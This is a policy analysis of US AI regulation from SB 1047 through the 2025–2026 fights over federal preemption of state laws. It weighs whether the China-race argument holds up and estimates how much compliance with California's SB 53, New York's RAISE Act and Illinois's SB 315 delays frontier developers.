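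The bill's effect on open-weight models is a more serious concern. Khosla cited a warning from the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica that under the bill the open-source AI used by Americans would come from "foreign nations". This is plausible because a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them or stop others from removing the safeguards. The bill took some account of this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. But the duty of reasonable care also covered "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and some altered ones, and developers had to consider in testing what other people might do to the model. Meta, which published its Llama models, could have decided out of legal caution to keep the largest ones private. Developers around the world might then have built on Chinese models instead. American models would have been less widely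 used, even though the best closed ones stayed as far ahead as before.

### The replies

Senator Scott Wiener answered OpenAI's letter the same day. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said that the company "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to state enforcement and to the state board, but it had not criticized the tests or the shutdown requirement. Wiener agreed that Congress would be the better place for such a law but doubted that Congress would act. Kohler adds that Wiener was willing to let a strong federal law preempt his own, and the bill's final text gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted. SB 1047 would therefore not have prevented the federal framework OpenAI wanted.

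Wiener replied to the relocation argument that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. This is also relevant to Khosla's complaint about one-sided rules, because a Chinese company that offered a covered model to Californians would have had the same duties as OpenAI, at least on paper. But California could not regulate a Chinese laboratory that served only Chinese customers, and it would have struggled to collect fines in China.

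Wiener also argued that testing models for their ability to cause catastrophe could only make the country safer. He had support from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Shanahan called the bill a "balanced legislative proposal" that dealt with the most dangerous near-term risks to civil society and national security. Because both men had worked on the threats in question, their endorsements carry more weight on how serious those threats are than on whether the bill would cause delays, which depends on how AI companies schedule their work.

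Several writers accused the bill's critics of misdescribing it. The start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that this was false, as were the claims that the bill would ban open-source releases and drive companies out of the state. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, also called the jail claim false and traced how other errors spread. Members of Congress made false claims about the bill in a letter, Nancy Pelosi cited the letter in her statement of opposition, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. The bill never made it a crime to fail to foresee misuse, but the jail claim did have a distant basis in the text. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that developers at that stage had to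 certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so an executive who lied to the state could have faced prosecution.

Lessig (2024), a Harvard law professor, went through the congressional letter point by point in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*. Its signatories wrote that the bill forced companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist, when it only required them to "consider" such guidance. They also wrote that the bill would make developers liable whenever someone misused an open model. Lessig replied that a developer would be liable only for failing to take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. He is right about the text, but he says little about how little anyone knew about what a court would consider reasonable care in publishing a model that others could alter.

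Supporters also gave simplified accounts of the bill. Wiener told Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June version already allowed suits over an imminent threat, and the final text let the attorney general ask a court for an order before any harm occurred.

### Could it have slowed developers enough to matter?

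Khosla, Kelly and OpenAI did not estimate the delay in weeks or months, so the best available guide is the text of the bill. It created no licence and no waiting period. A company could release a model as soon as it had done its own tests, and its first statement of compliance was due within 30 days after the release. Engineers could work on other things during the yearly audits. According to the Assembly committee, the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to be doing. The tests would therefore have added little time unless the developers were exaggerating, in which case the law would have slowed them more, but there would also have been a better reason to pass it.

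How far a delay sets a company back over several models depends on whether it comes before or after training. A company that spends an extra month testing each finished model can train the next one in the meantime, so it ends up about a month behind however many models it makes. Extra work before each training run adds up from one model to the next. SB 1047 required three large tasks before training: the security measures, the shutdown capability and the protocol. All three would have been slow to set up the first time but fairly quick to update for later models.

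Of the bill's requirements, security would probably have taken the longest to meet. A laboratory whose defences could not keep out state hackers might have had to postpone a training run while it improved them. People worried about China have the least reason to object to this delay, because better defences would have made American models harder to steal. Such theft was Jason Matheny's concern at the Senate hearing in 2023.

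The ban on models with an unreasonable risk could have caused much longer delays. It had no time limit, and it covered most internal use, so a company could not have used a dangerous model to design its next one. But the ban would have applied only to a model that might well help someone cause mass casualties or wreck critical infrastructure. A defender of the China argument therefore has to claim that the United States should use or release such a model anyway.

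Legal uncertainty is the opponents' best reason to expect the bill to delay ordinary models. In a letter about the bill, House Science Committee Democrats called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said standards and evaluations were still badly underdeveloped. Although they weren't arguing about China, their point supports opponents who were. If nobody agrees on which tests are good enough, a careful company may spend longer on testing or legal review than the law requires.

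Together, these provisions might have delayed a well-run company's first covered model by a few weeks and each later one by less, unless the company had good reason to hold a model back. This estimate is based on the bill's wording, since the bill never took effect. A delay of a few weeks could matter if China were only a few weeks behind. Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the bill would hand China the lead would be true only if the gap were that small or the delay were longer, and the firm never showed that the bill would cause a longer delay.

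### The veto

The China argument did not stop the legislature from passing SB 1047. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, records an Assembly vote of 49 to 15, and the Senate gave its final approval by 29 to 9. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May, so the bill lost some support over the summer even though amendments had made it milder. Opponents raised many objections, so nobody can say how many votes the China argument changed.

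Newsom (2024) did not mention China in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. Smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI was developing.

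Newsom sided with Wiener on the question OpenAI had raised. He disagreed with those who thought California had no part in regulating AI's implications for national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. But he worried about holding back innovation, and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state. Those remarks could reflect fear of China, but they could also reflect concern about jobs and tax revenue.

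Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom's stated reasons for the veto contradicted each other. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summed them up as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, doubts that these were the real reasons and points to wealthy opponents close to the governor. One was the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. This is the losing side's account, and it doesn't reveal what Conway said to Newsom or whether China came up. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter frontier AI law that Wiener also wrote, exactly a year after the veto.

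## The attempts since 2025 to block state AI laws

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no state had a law written for frontier developers. Within six months, OpenAI and Google, which had both lobbied against the bill, asked the White House to protect them from state rules on frontier models. Republicans in Congress and then President Trump went further and tried to stop most state regulation of AI.

### What the companies asked for in March 2025

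The Trump administration had invited proposals for an "AI Action Plan". OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March with a 15-page submission signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January, although he judged its reasoning "at best on par with several US models".

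Lehane listed four Chinese advantages. Two were the state's power to direct money, energy and talent, and its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, through which it could pressure other countries to adopt Chinese AI. The other two came from Western law. One was copyright, and the other was what he called "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that American states were writing laws that are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He cited a count of 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and called them a "patchwork".

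He proposed a narrower remedy than that number suggests. OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership in which companies would share information about their models with the Commerce Department. In return, they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane's only example of such a rule was SB 1047, which never became law. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) quotes him as saying that part of the incentive to volunteer should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that preemption would require an act of Congress.

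OpenAI also used China to support a request that had little to do with safety. Copyright owners were suing the company over its training data, and it wanted the government to defend "fair use", the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lost fair use, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Meyer (2025) reported both requests in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. The copyright claim leaves out a middle possibility, that OpenAI would have to pay for licences. Licensing would cost the company money and might leave it with less data, but nothing in the submission shows that America would lose its lead as a result.

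OpenAI's estimates of delay were mostly for federal procedures, and it gave none for state AI laws. It wrote that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent, and that clearing a company's premises for classified work could take a year or longer.

Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, and for copyright exceptions that would let developers train on published material. Just Security, a law and policy site, names Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, when describing concerns about "fragmented" state rules. However, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared the submissions and found that the largest companies wanted different things. Anthropic's submission, for instance, focused on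 government testing of models and tighter export controls.

### The ten-year moratorium

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025. All four witnesses came from industry: Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Cruz asked about a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws. Altman said he wasn't sure what that meant, but that a single, light federal approach sounded good and he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of rules. In 2023 he had told senators that tools like his should require a licence. Smith said the race with China would be decided by whose technology the rest of the world adopted.

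Within days, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their budget bill. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted criminal laws and laws that applied equally to other technology. OpenAI had offered to cooperate with the federal government in exchange for relief from state laws, but the House demanded nothing from the companies and did not replace the state safety rules with federal ones. The moratorium also covered hiring software and political deepfakes, which have little to do with training frontier models. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

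In the Senate, a budget bill may contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses. She abandoned it a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

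The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* attributes that margin to the popularity of state AI laws. The margin probably overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted to strike his own provision after the deal collapsed. But he could not keep a majority behind even the shorter version, although his party controlled the Senate.

### Republicans for state powers, and Murphy's charge of fraud

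Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium in May. In June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas did the same, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed it too. They were concerned less with China than with the right of states to protect people from deepfakes, scams and harm to children. Their objections were hard for Cruz to counter, because someone can be as hawkish on China as he is and still support state protections such as Tennessee's for musicians.

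Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, attacked the China argument itself. Axios reports that in a mid-2025 op-ed he called it a "fraud" by companies that only wanted profit. Murphy agreed that America should want the jobs and political power that come from dominating the AI market, and that American standards were better than Chinese ones, but he didn't expect the industry to deliver either if it got its way. According to an aide, companies and investors had told him on a trip to Silicon Valley that March that everything was worth it to beat China. Murphy came away convinced that the companies were really racing to beat each other to market. He also recalled that AI leaders such as Altman had embraced regulation in his office, then backed away from it once Trump returned to power.

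Altman's change of position is on the public record, but it doesn't prove fraud. R1 had appeared in the meantime, and a company could sincerely have decided that the American lead had shrunk. Murphy's argument about the race between American companies is stronger. If they would resist delay even without a Chinese rival, their warnings about China need independent evidence. OpenAI's 2025 submission offered little on how much delay state laws would cause.

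### What Trump ordered in December 2025

Republican leaders tried later in 2025 to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December. In the order, which does not name China, Trump wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries" and that American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it.

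Trump made three complaints against state laws. They create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is hardest on start-ups. Some force developers to build ideological bias into their models. And some regulate conduct beyond the state's own borders. Since a president cannot repeal a state law, he directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states by other means:

| Agency | Task | Deadline |
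|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Form a task force to sue states, on the grounds that their laws burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny states with listed laws the money left over from a federal broadband programme | 11 March 2026 |
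| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones | 90 days after the Commerce list |

He also told agencies to see whether they could attach similar conditions to other grants, and told his advisers to draft a preemption bill. The bill would not override state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or states' own use of AI.

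Scott Wiener told The New Republic that it was "a fever dream" to think a president could nullify state law by executive order. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, made much the same point, as OpenAI had in a footnote in March. The order's defenders can reply that Trump only told agencies to use powers they already had. The extent of those powers is uncertain. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. It is therefore not enough for Justice Department lawyers to show that a California AI law changes what companies do in Texas.

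### How many regimes are there?

The patchwork claim is that differing state laws could help China catch up in AI. An American developer that sells nationwide has to learn and follow the laws of every state, while a Chinese developer at home answers to one national government. On this argument, the extra legal and engineering work slows the American developer and closes the gap between them.

The 781 measures in OpenAI's submission were bills, and most bills never become law. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 46 states that enacted some AI legislation in 2025, but much of that legislation does not affect frontier AI labs. No state had a frontier AI law when OpenAI wrote to the White House or when the House passed the moratorium. When Trump signed his order, only California had one, SB 53, and it had not yet taken effect. New York's governor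 signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in 2026.

A fair count should also include laws that bind frontier developers because of what they sell. *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Baker Botts, lists possible targets of the order beyond the frontier laws, including a California law on disclosing training data and state rules on deepfakes, chatbots and automated hiring decisions. Many of these apply to OpenAI because its chatbot is used across the country. Most of them govern a product or its use, so a company could be late in adding a notice to its chatbot in one state without delaying the training of its next model.

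The number of state laws matters less than how much they differ. If three states each require a safety plan, a developer can write one plan that meets the strictest version and send it to all three. The New Republic describes New York's law as a replica of California's. It also reports that OpenAI asked Newsom to treat the company as compliant with California's requirements because it had signed a voluntary European Union code, which suggests that OpenAI expected the same compliance work to satisfy several governments. In February 2026 two House Republicans complained to the Commerce Secretary about a "patchwork of conflicting state AI laws", naming Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). Colorado's act concerns discrimination in decisions about people and the RAISE Act concerns catastrophic risks from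 frontier models, so a company can easily obey both.

The claim is most convincing for small companies. A start-up that sells hiring or medical software in thirty states may face several definitions of a "high-risk" system and have no legal department. It also has to guess what the next legislature will do. These burdens could slow the adoption of AI, but they fall mainly on companies other than the labs whose models determine the capability gap.

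A draft of Trump's order attacked SB 53 as "burdensome", The New Republic reports, but the only state law named in the final version is Colorado's. Trump objected that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might make models give false answers. This objection, too, would apply even if no other state had passed an AI law and the US were not competing with China.

China's single national government also regulates AI, and Toner, Xiao and Ding described in 2023 how its rules held Chinese developers back. The patchwork claim, like OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, is an argument for uniform rules, so Trump's supporters need a separate argument for making those rules "minimally burdensome."

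### Lawsuits and broadband money in 2026

Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, reviewed the order's progress for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026 (WLF, 2026). Only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Commerce had not published its list, so the FCC could not proceed either. The FCC's standard was the part of the order best suited to blocking frontier laws, which mostly require disclosure.

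The task force got its chance when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Brett Shumate, a department official, said that "America's success in the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day not to enforce the law for the time being, and three days later the court blocked enforcement.

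Jung counts this as the task force's first victory. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled on the suits. No judge therefore decided whether the order's legal theories were sound. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement, based mainly on notices, on 14 May. He had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuit may only have sped up a change he already wanted.

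On 1 July, nearly four months late, the FTC published a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's was "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) noted that Colorado had already repealed its law by then. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its theory covers only laws that change what a model tells its users, so it would not apply to a duty to publish a safety plan.

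In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes people in photographs appear undressed, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Whatever the legal merits, this technology seems unlikely to help the United States stay ahead of China.

The broadband threat involves much more money. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that about $20 billion remained on hold in June. Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, told a House hearing that there was "no final decision" on tying the money to state AI laws. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress had never made the money depend on whether a state regulates AI. States were still waiting on 30 September, when six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins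 and Bill Cassidy, wrote to press for guidance on how states could spend the money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

Federal threats can deter states from passing AI laws even before they are carried out. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that fear of losing broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. Tech Policy Press found that 29 states had enacted AI legislation by the middle of 2026, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, and suggests that the federal campaign may be one reason. Part of the drop occurred because Texas and three other states hold no regular legislative session in even-numbered years.

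### Congress again

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Blackburn, who had blocked the moratorium, released a draft bill that would override state laws conflicting with its provisions. In June Jay Obernolte, who had objected to the pause letter in 2023, joined the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan in proposing a three-year ban on state rules aimed at how AI models are developed. The proposal would still have let states regulate how people use AI.

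This was far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but it still drew criticism. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Jung adds that a House commission on AI did not consider it a basis for "productive dialogue", and that Anthropic wanted any preemption "construed narrowly".

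Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the frontier laws. So the sponsors had dropped most of the moratorium's targets and kept the ones that bear most directly on frontier developers. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could go beyond it.

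By then, Republicans were also criticizing the China argument. Mitt Romney, the former senator from Utah, complained on 24 November that the United States had rushed AI along without safeguards in order to stay ahead of China, while selling China the chips to catch up. It "smells of profit, corruption and perhaps worse", he wrote in a post quoted in *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* (Adams, 2026).

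By early December 2026, Congress had passed no preemption law. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Under Trahan's version of a federal standard, developers would have to meet the federal minimum plus any stricter requirements in California, New York or Illinois, so OpenAI would still have to comply with state laws.

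## What SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law cost developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly require developers to produce documents, the most important being a published framework for managing catastrophic risks. None of the three requires a regulator's approval before a developer trains or releases a model. Complying could still slow developers down, and there is enough written evidence to estimate roughly by how much.

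### What the three laws require

The laws' definitions are nearly identical. AGORA's archived copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

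Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill that would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not bar releases and closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's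 *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

The table compares the laws as they now stand, and gives New York's signed version in brackets where it differed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 (as signed: 90 days after becoming law) | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
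| Who has most of the duties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same (as signed: a test based on the cost of compute) | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
| New models | Transparency report by the day of release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Same | Same |
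| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Bar on risky releases | None | None (as signed: yes) | None |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Statement every year, plus a share of the costs |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | Protected |
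| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million (as signed: $10 million, then $30 million) | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three laws includes the SB 1047 provisions that could have delayed a training run. Developers don't have to build a shutdown capability or meet a security standard before training begins. They must explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but they set their own thresholds. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose their risks and leaves the public to judge them.

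New York and Illinois forbid large developers to develop or deploy a frontier model without a current registration statement. Although this resembles a licensing requirement, the statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

The leading laboratories were also doing much of this work already. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, and the law lets developers include the transparency report in the system card they commonly publish with a new model. The law therefore adds only the cost of what it requires beyond a company's existing practice, which is less than the full cost of safety testing.

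### From dollars to days

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has made the most explicit estimate of what frontier laws cost. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous capabilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. Since companies pay higher salaries, he allowed $25 million for a developer to do similar work itself. He put the cost of training GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add between 0.03 and 0.1 percent to that cost.

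His overall figure of 1 percent is higher because the lab staff he asked said most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be demanded next. If the United States can train a model with ten times as much compute as China's best, a 2 percent increase in costs reduces that advantage to about 9.8 times.

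He also wrote that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth roughly one to two years, which makes it possible to convert the loss into time. Suppose that every tenfold increase is worth the same number of days, and that a developer with a fixed budget buys less compute when its costs rise. Then

days lost = D × log₁₀(1 + c)

where D is the value of a tenfold advantage, 365 to 730 days, and c is the increase in training costs.

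| Increase in training costs | What is left of a tenfold compute lead | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (testing alone) | 9.99 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| 1 percent (the laboratory staff's figure) | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| 2 percent (with audits and chip location) | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10 percent | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100 percent | 5 times | 3½ to 7 months |

The last two rows come from Alexander's own worries that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might eventually be ten such burdens, at which point regulation could decide a close race. By the same formula, regulation would have to raise training costs by at least 78 percent to set the country back six months.

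The formula does not include the size of the American lead, so the result would not change if the lead turned out to be smaller than tenfold. Three to six days would then be a larger share of that lead.

The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. The budget for GPT-6 was a guess, and the result depends a good deal on whether compliance costs grow with the size of a training run. If the run costs $1 billion instead of $25 billion, $25 million of testing adds 2.5 percent, equivalent to four to eight days. The staff's 1 percent of a $25 billion run is $250 million. If a developer had to spend that much regardless of the run's size, it would add 25 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run, equivalent to five to ten weeks. It seems unlikely that a set of published plans and incident reports would cost $250 million, but nobody has published a company's actual compliance costs, and Alexander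 doesn't say how many people he asked.

A larger problem is that compliance can delay a developer without adding to its spending on chips. If lawyers take an extra week to approve a transparency report, the developer loses that week, which is longer than the whole loss in the 2 percent row. The staff's figure was supposed to include delay, but a percentage of training costs is an odd way to measure it. Employees' attention is also hard to put a dollar figure on. A company can't hire people who understand its newest model well enough to write about its risks as quickly as it can order more chips, and some of the people who do this writing would otherwise be improving the model.

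As with SB 1047's tests before release, these delays do not add up from one model to the next, because these laws require documents at release and on fixed dates. A developer can also limit the delay by writing most of the report during training. A few days to a few weeks therefore seems a fair estimate of the delay under the three laws as written, with the upper end likely only if a developer handles compliance poorly or has very cautious lawyers.

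### Evidence since January 2026

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, but there was still little data on what it had cost developers. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first summary of incident reports from 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three will cover safety incidents, but they don't have to include how much developers spent or whether they postponed releases.

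Law firms that advise developers give the best indication so far of what the laws cost. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) told clients in July that companies which had already prepared for the California and New York laws would not need "any significant new outlay of resources for more than a year", and that their existing programmes should need only modest adjustments. A firm that sells compliance advice has no obvious reason to play down the work. ZwillGen warned that SB 53 might require developers to overhaul their existing transparency and risk practices. These assessments are compatible because ZwillGen was describing the first law a company had to meet and Latham & Watkins the third. Together they suggest that most of the cost comes once, when a developer sets up its compliance programme, though neither firm gave a dollar figure.

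Latham & Watkins' alert mentions no delayed release, and neither does the summary of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment published in November. Developers kept releasing models. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April and had two more models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in use by June. These releases rule out a long stoppage at Anthropic, but not a delay of a week or two, because nobody knows when the models would have appeared without the law.

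In the clearest government interruption of the year, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls on 12 June. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to deny access to every foreign national, wherever they were. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, and had done so by 6 July, when the Washington Examiner published *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). The order cut off many of the models' users for up to three and a half weeks, while federal officials were describing state laws as the obstacle to American leadership. In November, Anthropic also chose to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, far longer than the three to six days implied by a 2 percent increase in costs.

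Zimmermann reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed, although it was the strictest of the three. Only the year before, OpenAI had asked the White House for protection from state rules on frontier models. The endorsements suggest that neither company expected the law to make it lose the race, since companies don't usually support laws they think will do that. They may, however, support a law that is harder on smaller competitors or that heads off something worse. The rest of the industry was less friendly to the bill, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a fierce lobbying campaign against it.

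Some free-market analysts have accepted this kind of law too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53's cost in later years depends partly on questions California has yet to settle. The ones Ziosi lists are which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how the state should sort incident reports. Since working on the study, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives the reports. If the state accepted a short, general framework, it would impose almost no burden on a laboratory that already had one, but if it demanded a full account of each test and decision, the specialists who run the tests would have to write it.

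### The opponents' best case

The strongest objection to the estimate above is that it considers each law's cost separately. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), Patrick McLaughlin, an economist there, describes a "50-state tollbooth problem." He compares AI companies to merchants shipping goods down the Rhine in medieval Germany, where one toll did little harm but many could make a voyage not worth the trouble. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 state AI bills and 150 enacted laws, though most of these have little to do with frontier training. Thierer connected the objection to China in his testimony to Congress (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*), saying that a costly patchwork would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" as the race was getting under way.

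If all fifty states passed a frontier law, and each added 1 percent to training costs with no overlap, the formula implies that costs would rise by half and American developers would lose two to four months, which would be a serious loss. But the three laws that exist are close copies of one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law "closely mirrors" the other two, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states coordinated them on purpose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same focus on published safety frameworks in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. Where the deadlines for incident reports differ, a developer can satisfy all of them by meeting the shortest.

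The laws also allow compliance with federal rules to replace some or all of their own requirements. California and New York may accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reports. Illinois lets federal compliance replace its whole act, provided the federal rules include independent audits. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, wants Congress to pass a single preemptive statute because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Even if Congress set a federal standard without overriding state law, these clauses would spare companies some of that patchwork.

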